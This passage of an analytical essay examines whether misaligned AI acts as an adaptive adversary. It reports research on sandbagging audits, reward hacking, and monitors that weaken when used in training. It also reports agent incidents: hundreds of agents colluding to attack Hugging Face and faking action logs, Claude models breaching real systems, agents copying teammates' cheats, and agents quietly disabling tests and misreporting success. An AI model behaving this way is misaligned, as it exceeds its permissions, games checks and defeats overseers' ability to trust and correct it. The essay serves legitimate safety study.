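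In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues set a harder test. Their red team trained two models to hide some of their ability in tests, and added three harmless models, two of them with odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They were confident that only one model was fit for use, and that model was hiding its ability. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still slightly worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and a handful of models can't support any statistical guarantee.

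Unlike role-play, games like these can help a developer estimate how likely its model is to be hostile. Suppose that there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden hostile aim, and that games show the auditors catching 80% of such models while wrongly accusing 10% of harmless ones. If the auditors then clear the model, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 0.5%. If they accuse it, the chance rises to about 14%. Auditors who do no better than a coin toss, like those in the sandbagging game, would leave the chance at 2% whatever they concluded.

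This calculation assumes that auditors find real hidden aims about as easily as planted ones. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not be representative of those in real models. Taylor and colleagues compare their red team to a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. They think the red team's models may be harder to detect than ones that learn to sandbag by accident, but that a real sandbagging model could be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' attempts to expose it.

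Auditing games are also still partly circular, because researchers gave the models their hidden aims. The games show that training can produce such a model, but not how often ordinary training does. To find that out, auditors would have to examine models in which nobody had planted a hidden aim.

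## How training can defeat a check without any intent

To measure how often training gives ordinary models hidden aims, auditors need a test that training hasn't already made unreliable. Pope's 99% argument seems to rule out this problem. Pope argues that gradient descent won't shift its tendencies to defeat a technique that works, because it isn't plotting against anyone.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights by the same rule whatever the developer does. But the weights it produces depend on the score it is raising, and developers sometimes make their checks part of that score.

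### How a rare trick takes over

Suppose a developer trains a model to write working programs and scores each program with automated tests. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time. One attempt in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the tests, and always passes even though the program doesn't work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts then grows fivefold each round. After five rounds, exploits make up about three-quarters of all attempts.

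Reward hacking can arise by selection alone, without anyone looking for a flaw in the check. The model's attempts vary, and training reinforces whichever ones score well, including any that happen to exploit a flaw, much as an antibiotic leaves behind the bacteria that happen to resist it.

The test score here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a proxy tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

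### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others come from the first paper.

| Type | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing errors that happen to raise the score | A basketball team drafts players on height alone |
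| Extremal | Extreme scores come from conditions in which the usual link between score and goal breaks down | A gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | The people using the measure change something that the link depended on | A company builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

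The regressional and extremal types need only selection pressure, while the adversarial type needs an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. Gradient descent has no goals, so it can't cause the adversarial type, but a check is still exposed to the other three.

It can be hard to tell which type has occurred. In the cobra story (which may be a legend), the authorities gave people a reason to raise the measure, and people did so in a way that defeated the purpose. A model that exploits flawed tests fits this description if high scores have become its goal. If it has only picked up habits that training happened to reward, the failure involves no adversary, though the programs it writes could be identical.

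Regressional errors are fairly mild on their own. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a real gain in quality, so choosing higher scores still gives better results. True quality would fall as the score rises only if something else also went wrong.

### How far developers can push a proxy

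True quality does fall in practice, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it falls in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as the true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels, used these proxies to improve a language model's answers, and compared the proxies' scores with the large model's.

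Their simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks its favourite. The language model's weights never change, so it can't be learning to fool the proxy. Even so, the true reward first rose with n and later fell, following the formula

true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model would normally write. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The true reward peaks where the curve's slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b), and it falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

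If a = 1 and b = 0.25 (figures invented for illustration), the true reward peaks at d = 2, which means a divergence of 4, or about 147 answers to choose from. The true reward there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, compared with 0.83 for the best of 10 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and his co-authors tried, it falls to 0.66. With about 24 million, it is back to zero, and the developer would do just as well to take the first answer the model writes, even though the proxy's score has risen the whole time.

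Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using at most 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, they found a similar rise and fall, with b log d in place of bd. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal type of Goodhart's law. They didn't expect the adversarial type, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

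Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

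√(min(log M, K))

where K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further selection risks doing harm. In their experiments M went from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

### Putting a monitor into the reward

More recent work concerns models that cheat outright on their tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a related model trained with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it comes from a single model family.

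An obvious remedy is to have a monitor look for cheating during training and penalise what it finds. Whether this works depends on what kind of mistakes the monitor makes. Suppose that in the earlier example it catches 90% of cheats, which then score nothing. If it misses the other 10% at random, a cheat succeeds only 10% of the time, compared with 20% for honest work, so cheating dies out. But suppose there are ten equally common kinds of cheat, and the monitor always catches nine and always misses the tenth. The tenth kind still succeeds every time, so its frequency relative to honest work still grows fivefold each round. It starts out only a tenth as common as cheating overall, but that delays the point at which it becomes dominant by less than two rounds.

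Wong, Engels and Nanda found much the same in practice in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained a small language model on programming tasks with a known loophole, running each version of the experiment ten times. The model learned to use the loophole without being prompted to. When they used realistic monitors to penalise this, most runs still ended in cheating. They also built artificial monitors that gave the correct verdict except for errors introduced at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

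One of the realistic monitors read the model's internal activity. The model first came to cheat in ways this monitor had always been bad at recognising. Later its internal activity also shifted, which made the monitor work less well. The model was small and wrote out no reasoning before it answered, and selection explains the result without assuming that it had a plan. A monitor built from examples of the same loophole did suppress the cheating. But in new runs the internal activity shifted away from that monitor too, so a check can become less effective while the model's behaviour still looks good.

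Training doesn't always defeat a monitor. Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to design better monitors for two other tasks, and some of these kept cheating down to the level seen before training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating answers after researchers had used the monitors to adjust a model's reward. When training instead changed the model's weights directly to lower the monitor's reading, the monitor flagged none of those answers. Since the answers were the same, the model's internal response to them must have changed.

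These two results partly conflict, because Wong's models shifted their internal activity even under ordinary reward penalties. How a check is used in training clearly matters, but researchers don't yet have a reliable rule for which uses are safe.

Training can also defeat monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that penalising what such a monitor finds can remove the visible evidence faster than the behaviour. In DeepMind's 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring a model during training, but caution that using the monitor's verdict as a training signal could lead to the model "hiding the bad behavior rather than removing it". Selection can have this effect without any intent to hide, since it makes the behaviour that the monitor detects rarer and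 leaves the rest alone.

Leading developers already avoid putting direct pressure on their models' reasoning, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). This helps preserve a monitor that works, but it can't fix a poor one. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models on flawed rewards instead of against a monitor. A monitor that read the models' reasoning still flagged an average of only 18% of their attempts to cheat. The paper notes that models tend to discuss only what the prompt brings up, so their reasoning may not mention the cheating.

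### A thousand training outcomes

Selection can weaken a check without being a search for a hostile model. Shlegeris concludes in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that what matters is how common hostile models are among those training might produce, not whether any exist. If half of the possible models were aligned, he writes, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

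Suppose a training method has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, 10 of which are hostile models. The developer tests the finished model once. The test passes every harmless model and catches nine of the ten hostile ones. Of the 991 models that would pass, one is hostile, so a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. The test has cut the risk tenfold, even though one hostile model can pass it.

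Now suppose that the hostile models can recognise the test and behave well while it lasts. All ten pass, and the risk stays at 1%. Training produced the same proportion of hostile models as before, so the difference comes only from how those models behave during the test.

A developer can also end up at 1% without any model recognising the test. Suppose the developer makes the test part of the reward, and each of the nine hostile models it would have caught has a close neighbour that is just as hostile but passes. Training may then settle on the neighbours.

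| How the developer uses the test | Hostile models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a passing model is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on a finished model that doesn't recognise it | 1 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Once, on a finished model that recognises it if hostile | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| As part of the reward, with training removing only the signs of hostility | 10 | 990 | 1% |

In both of the last two rows, the developer sees a model that passes the test, but the remedies differ. If hostile models recognise the test, the developer needs one that they can't tell from ordinary work. If the test was part of the reward, a new test that wasn't used in training may be enough.

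The two problems can also occur together. If a model loses reward for failing the test, training will favour a hostile model that recognises the test over one that doesn't. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites research suggesting that models that learn to exploit their rewards may go on to more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage or pretending to be aligned. Training, which has no intent of its own, might therefore help produce the adversary that Pope agrees would be dangerous.

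### Retraining until a model passes

A developer who keeps the test out of the reward may still discard any model that fails and train another. The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the effect on the test need not be just a slower version of the damage done by training against it.

In the post's example, a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model only 10% of the time, and the developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. So if the developer picks training ideas at random and discards every failure, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and a small change to a misaligned model can make it pass, the chance is probably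 still about 10%.

In the post's analogy, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it turns out to speak French. Bob puts up a poster showing the sentence and the prize for translating it. The first person to walk past looks up the translation and takes the money.

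Retraining in Alice's way would also leave the risk in the thousand-outcome example at 0.1%, however many models the developer discarded. But after a failure, most developers would usually look at what went wrong, change the data or the settings, and try again. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that using a check to help decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings creates some pressure toward models that pass the check. It compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set, much like the statisticians who reuse a holdout. The blog post accepts that a guided search can make a test less reliable, but says that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the test directly.

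FAR.AI also writes that the "adversary" of a check may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", meaning gradient descent. FAR.AI is right that a process doesn't have to be clever to find a check's weak points, but gradient descent isn't an adversary in the stricter sense, because it doesn't look for them in order to achieve anything.

A reply to the blog post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the attempts aren't independent. The same people, or people who talk to each other, come up with all the training ideas, so each failure is some evidence that the remaining ideas are bad too. After a long run of failures, a pass deserves less confidence than the 50% figure implies.

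The reply also argues that training on a test can be worth the cost. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

In the post's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models 10%, so the odds after a pass are even. Suppose that training on the test made every model pass, which would make the test worthless, but also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A model that passed would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, up from 50%. But the developer could no longer use the test to check whether the share had really risen, and would need evidence from another test kept in reserve.

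### When Pope's premise holds

Pope's argument is about a technique that a developer uses once, and it is sound in that case. If the check isn't part of the reward and its results don't guide later attempts, training can't respond to it, so a technique that works 99% of the time will keep working 99% of the time. The same applies to Pope's suggestions for raising that figure, such as having several models check each other, as long as developers use the results only to reject models.

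The premise that training doesn't favour the check's mistakes fails once the check is part of the reward, because gradient descent then reinforces behaviour the check wrongly approves. The premise also weakens when developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes. In either case, a success rate measured beforehand may be far too high, as it was for Wong's realistic monitors.

Training is still a more limited threat to a check than a person would be. It reinforces exploiting a check's mistakes only when doing so raises the score, and it stops once the developer removes the check from the reward. A hostile model, by contrast, would behave well during a test it recognised, even if it had never been rewarded for passing.

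## Whether current models behave like adaptive opponents

Training can produce a model that gets past a check without trying to, so getting past one doesn't show that the model is an opponent. What agents do when something blocks them is better evidence. There was little of this evidence in 2023, when Pope wrote that the pressure on ChatGPT's safeguards came from its users. There is much more now, partly because agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests.

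An adaptive opponent knows the defence, has an aim that the defence obstructs, can choose when to act, and learns from its attempts. The agents in these cases met some of these conditions much more clearly than others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest independent account of the Hugging Face attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for six days, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

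OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. By one estimate, 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

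The agents studied the defence closely but misunderstood it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They concluded from the benchmark's published paper that an automated grader would read the record of their actions and fail them for this. They spent days trying to get past this grader, but OpenAI had not set one up, and they could have passed by submitting the answers.

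They also got feedback that no single agent could have had. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it never learns how the grading went. Some agents therefore risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from about the grader. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part.

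To find out why, METR had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
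| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to learn about the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. Neither motive requires ill will towards OpenAI or Hugging Face.

The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. In the transcripts METR checked for this, it found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. But no agent tried to alert a human, and METR found only three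 to six that considered it.

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to fake some entries, all in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, though the behavior resembles scheming. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the report, gives a representative example of the worst cases, in which an agent proposed a malicious software change and described it misleadingly.

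So the agents clearly met three of the four conditions. They investigated the defence, had an aim that it obstructed, and learned from one another's attempts. There is less evidence that they chose when to attack. They attacked as soon as they found a way in, and they planned the attack in written reasoning that OpenAI could read afterwards.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The other, an unreleased research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it, and didn't have time to check the motives in the table carefully. It also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

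### Claude's incidents

Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents of this severity.

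In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It used what it obtained from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic first reported, in July 2026, that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September the company withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

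Anthropic reran the models from various points in the incidents after editing the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

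Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. The models kept working on the exercise for 10 to 34 hours and reacted to what they found, but don't seem to have been looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's defences.

Current models could defeat a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors failed to flag what Mythos 5 had done. They accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation, although there is no sign that the model made the claim to mislead them.

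Anthropic's retraction is also a reason for caution about METR's table of motives, which relies on what agents wrote about their own reasons. But the agents' actions make the table more believable. They had spent days on ways to fool the grader before attacking Hugging Face. One of the main organisers of that work seemed to lose interest in the attack when it turned up no link to the programs the agents had to break into. If the aim had been to damage Hugging Face or gain power, the organiser would probably not have lost interest at that point.

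Two later reports show that these weren't isolated events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

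Anthropic said these milder cases had minimal impact, but they matter here because the obstacles were ordinary. Human programmers often treat a tool's limits as faults to work around. An agent that treats every limit this way will eventually work around one that someone imposed deliberately.

Newer models seem to be less reckless. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 itself was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing real-world conclusions from the figures.

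### How cheating spreads between agents

Incidents like these have no control group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with control groups, involving 20,111 agents in total. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

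Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether that work had passed the automated tests. The results in the table come from several experiments with Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
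| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat without any label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had read it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

With the same weights, Luna either rarely cheated or nearly always did, depending on what it had just read. A developer who tested Luna alone and saw a 7% cheating rate would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team where one cheat has succeeded. Similarly, in the test by Jain, Hartmann and Li, an attacker's first attempt revealed little about its later ones.

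An agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat learns how to cheat and that the check lets the cheat through. Either fact would help an adversary. Vaid thinks the agents mostly took acceptance as permission, and some evidence supports this. When lone agents were told only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although nobody had shown them how. Among agents with an empty team record who weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. But permission can't be the whole explanation, since many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

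The effect of warnings is harder to explain by hostility. In one experiment, a message from an honest teammate pointing out the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. The agents already had the rule in their instructions, so a hostile agent would have had little reason to change its behavior unless it took the message as a sign that someone was watching. The warning was much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

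Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the difference between the companies is probably not stable.

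Agents can carry the habit over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Developers can therefore limit this kind of learning by controlling what passes from one agent to the next, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face attack.

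### Everyday coding work

Cybersecurity exercises and faulty tests put unusual pressure on agents, so they may exaggerate how often agents look for ways around a safeguard. In DeepMind's analysis of a million coding tasks, most of the events its monitoring flagged came from misread instructions or overeagerness, not adversarial intent.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked at 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in a similar share. Some changed a project's main code without authorisation or falsely said that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

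These results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang counts what agents did, while DeepMind's finding is about why they did it, and an agent can evade a check because it is eager to finish. But an agent that disables a test after reasoning that it shouldn't hasn't misread its instructions. If the 2% rate held across a million tasks, there would be 20,000 cases of evasion. The rate could easily differ elsewhere, because the sessions came from one public dataset and from the coding agents used at Transluce, the research organisation that did the study.

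### Recognising a test

Of the four conditions, choosing when to act matters most for scheming. A schemer has to recognise when it is safe to misbehave, so researchers have studied whether models can tell a test from real work and whether they behave differently as a result.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But in its reasoning the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that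 the model had partly learned to behave well when it suspected a test.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective of the test and telling it a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

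If models were saving their misbehaviour for real use, they should have misbehaved more there than in evaluations, but they misbehaved less. This is decent evidence that these six models weren't routinely doing so. It is much weaker evidence about a schemer that waits for a rare opportunity, because such a model would also behave well in nearly all of its real work, and one lapse in 100,000 tasks would hardly affect an average. The results also suggest that models act on their guesses about what an evaluator wants, a skill a schemer would need.

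### Incoherent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a reason to expect fewer schemers than the worst-case assumption might suggest. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

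Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The error is all bias if the model chooses the same wrong answer every time, but much of it is variance if the wrong answers are scattered. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

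Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, safety engineering would deserve more of the effort, because an erratic model has no consistent goal for safeguards to block.

Error-incoherence, however, is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, and it can rise while the model becomes safer or more dangerous. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.10, so its incoherence is 50%. A better model might have a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, which raises its incoherence to 75% even though its total error is less than half as large. Incoherence also doesn't measure how much damage the consistent part of the error could do.

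Hägele and colleagues raise a more serious limitation of their own work. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, consistent pursuit of the wrong objective would come to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking is such a case, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are probably better described this way.

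Erratic behaviour is also less reassuring when many agents work at once. METR's report describes many agents that crashed their own runs, set off false alarms or saw patterns that weren't there, but when one found something useful, it told the others. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way past a safeguard by chance, and that their attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 700 agents succeeds is then 99.9%. If the agents share what works, the group can behave like a persistent attacker even though most of its members are erratic.

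### The comparison with ape language

A different objection is that researchers see scheming because they expect to. AISI's *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers thought their animals used signs much as people use words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show this with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he studied video recordings, he found that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers.

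Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. They think research on scheming risks the same mistakes. A transcript in which a model appears to plot against its developers shows that the model can produce such text in that situation, but not that it has a lasting aim or would act the same way elsewhere.

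This criticism applies most directly to invented scenarios. Anthropic has published simulated deployments in which a model goes against a user's instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In earlier scenarios, models from several companies resorted to blackmail. Anthropic presents its newer cases as concrete examples of threats that would otherwise stay abstract, so that developers can measure similar failures. That is a reasonable use, but the scenarios can't show how common such motives are in real work.

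The evidence from 2026 partly answers the criticism. Nobody designed the Hugging Face attack to test whether agents would scheme, and the victims were real. Vaid and Anthropic also used controls of a kind that a single transcript lacks. Vaid compared agents that could see a way to cheat with agents that could not, and Anthropic varied the evidence it showed its models to see what they responded to.

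But the better evidence mostly shows agents breaking rules to finish a task or improve a score, which is different from scheming. METR's claims about motives are also still open to the objection from *Lessons from a Chimp*, since they come from AI agents' summaries of what other AI agents wrote. A sceptic could accept that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face and still doubt that "wanting to help the collective" describes a motive rather than just a style of writing.

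### Adaptive without being hostile

Many of the agents described here looked for a way around an obstacle because it stopped them from finishing a task, and they kept looking when their first attempts failed. They were neither making innocent mistakes nor secretly working against their developers, though much of the debate about misalignment assumes that a model does one or the other.

Such an agent is an adversary in the security engineer's sense. If it knows that its developer wouldn't approve, it is also misaligned. Like von Stengel's fare-dodgers, it needn't want to harm anyone. It may also have no aim that lasts beyond the task.

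While an agent is searching for a way around a safeguard, whether it is hostile makes little difference to the safeguard, but it greatly affects what else the developer can do. OpenAI could have removed much of the motive for the Hugging Face attack by screening out impossible tasks or by letting its agents report them without penalty. A schemer would report such tasks when that suited it and keep waiting for an opportunity. Even a good way to report problems isn't always enough, since all of Vaid's agents could report the faulty test and many cheated anyway.

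This refutes the claim that only users supply adversarial pressure. OpenAI asked its agents to break into particular programs, and no user asked them to attack Hugging Face. The pressure arguably still came from people, because OpenAI had set hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and had trained the agents to be persistent. Similarly, a company that pays large bonuses for meeting sales targets bears some of the blame if its staff falsify the figures. But the staff still work out how to get past the auditors, just as the agents themselves found the weaknesses in Hugging Face's defences.

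The refutation also does not depend on hacking exercises. Vaid's agents were solving ordinary programming problems, and Zhang's sessions came from everyday software work. Pope's description of ChatGPT in 2023 may well have been right, but it no longer describes the agents that companies use. This evidence does not affect his view of training.

The third step of the argument from control, that misalignment is an adaptive-adversary problem, is therefore true of some misaligned models. Their behaviour supports it, not the worst-case assumption. It isn't true of all misalignment, since the biased lending model still doesn't search for anything, and Anthropic's models seem to have been closer to reckless than to cunning.

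We don't know whether any current model is a schemer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exposed themselves for the sake of a benchmark score, which a model with long-term plans would have had good reason to avoid. This is some evidence that they weren't schemers, but searching for bad behaviour is unlikely to find a model that hides it well.

Two findings fit this picture less well. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, so their aims apparently extended beyond their assigned tasks. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain why they took requests from one another, but METR didn't investigate this. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if it was told that no outside observer would see the answer. Neither finding amounts to scheming, but a schemer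 would need both an aim beyond its task and a habit of saying different things depending on who is watching.

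## How the attacker's advantage changes when the attacker is one's own model

Suppose a developer's model is a schemer looking for a way past its safeguards. The developer has made this attacker and can examine it. Security engineers would normally expect the model to succeed because of the attacker-defender asymmetry, but they learned this pessimism from attackers over whom defenders had neither advantage. The model, however, also has some advantages that few human attackers have.

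### Anderson's bug hunt

A part-time attacker can beat a well-funded defender, as Anderson showed in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In Anderson's example, a member of the Irish Republican Army wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers, and an army security officer tries to find the computer's bugs first. The software has a million bugs, and a tester needs an average of a billion hours to find any particular one. The attacker has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. The officer has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together amount to ten million hours of testing a year.

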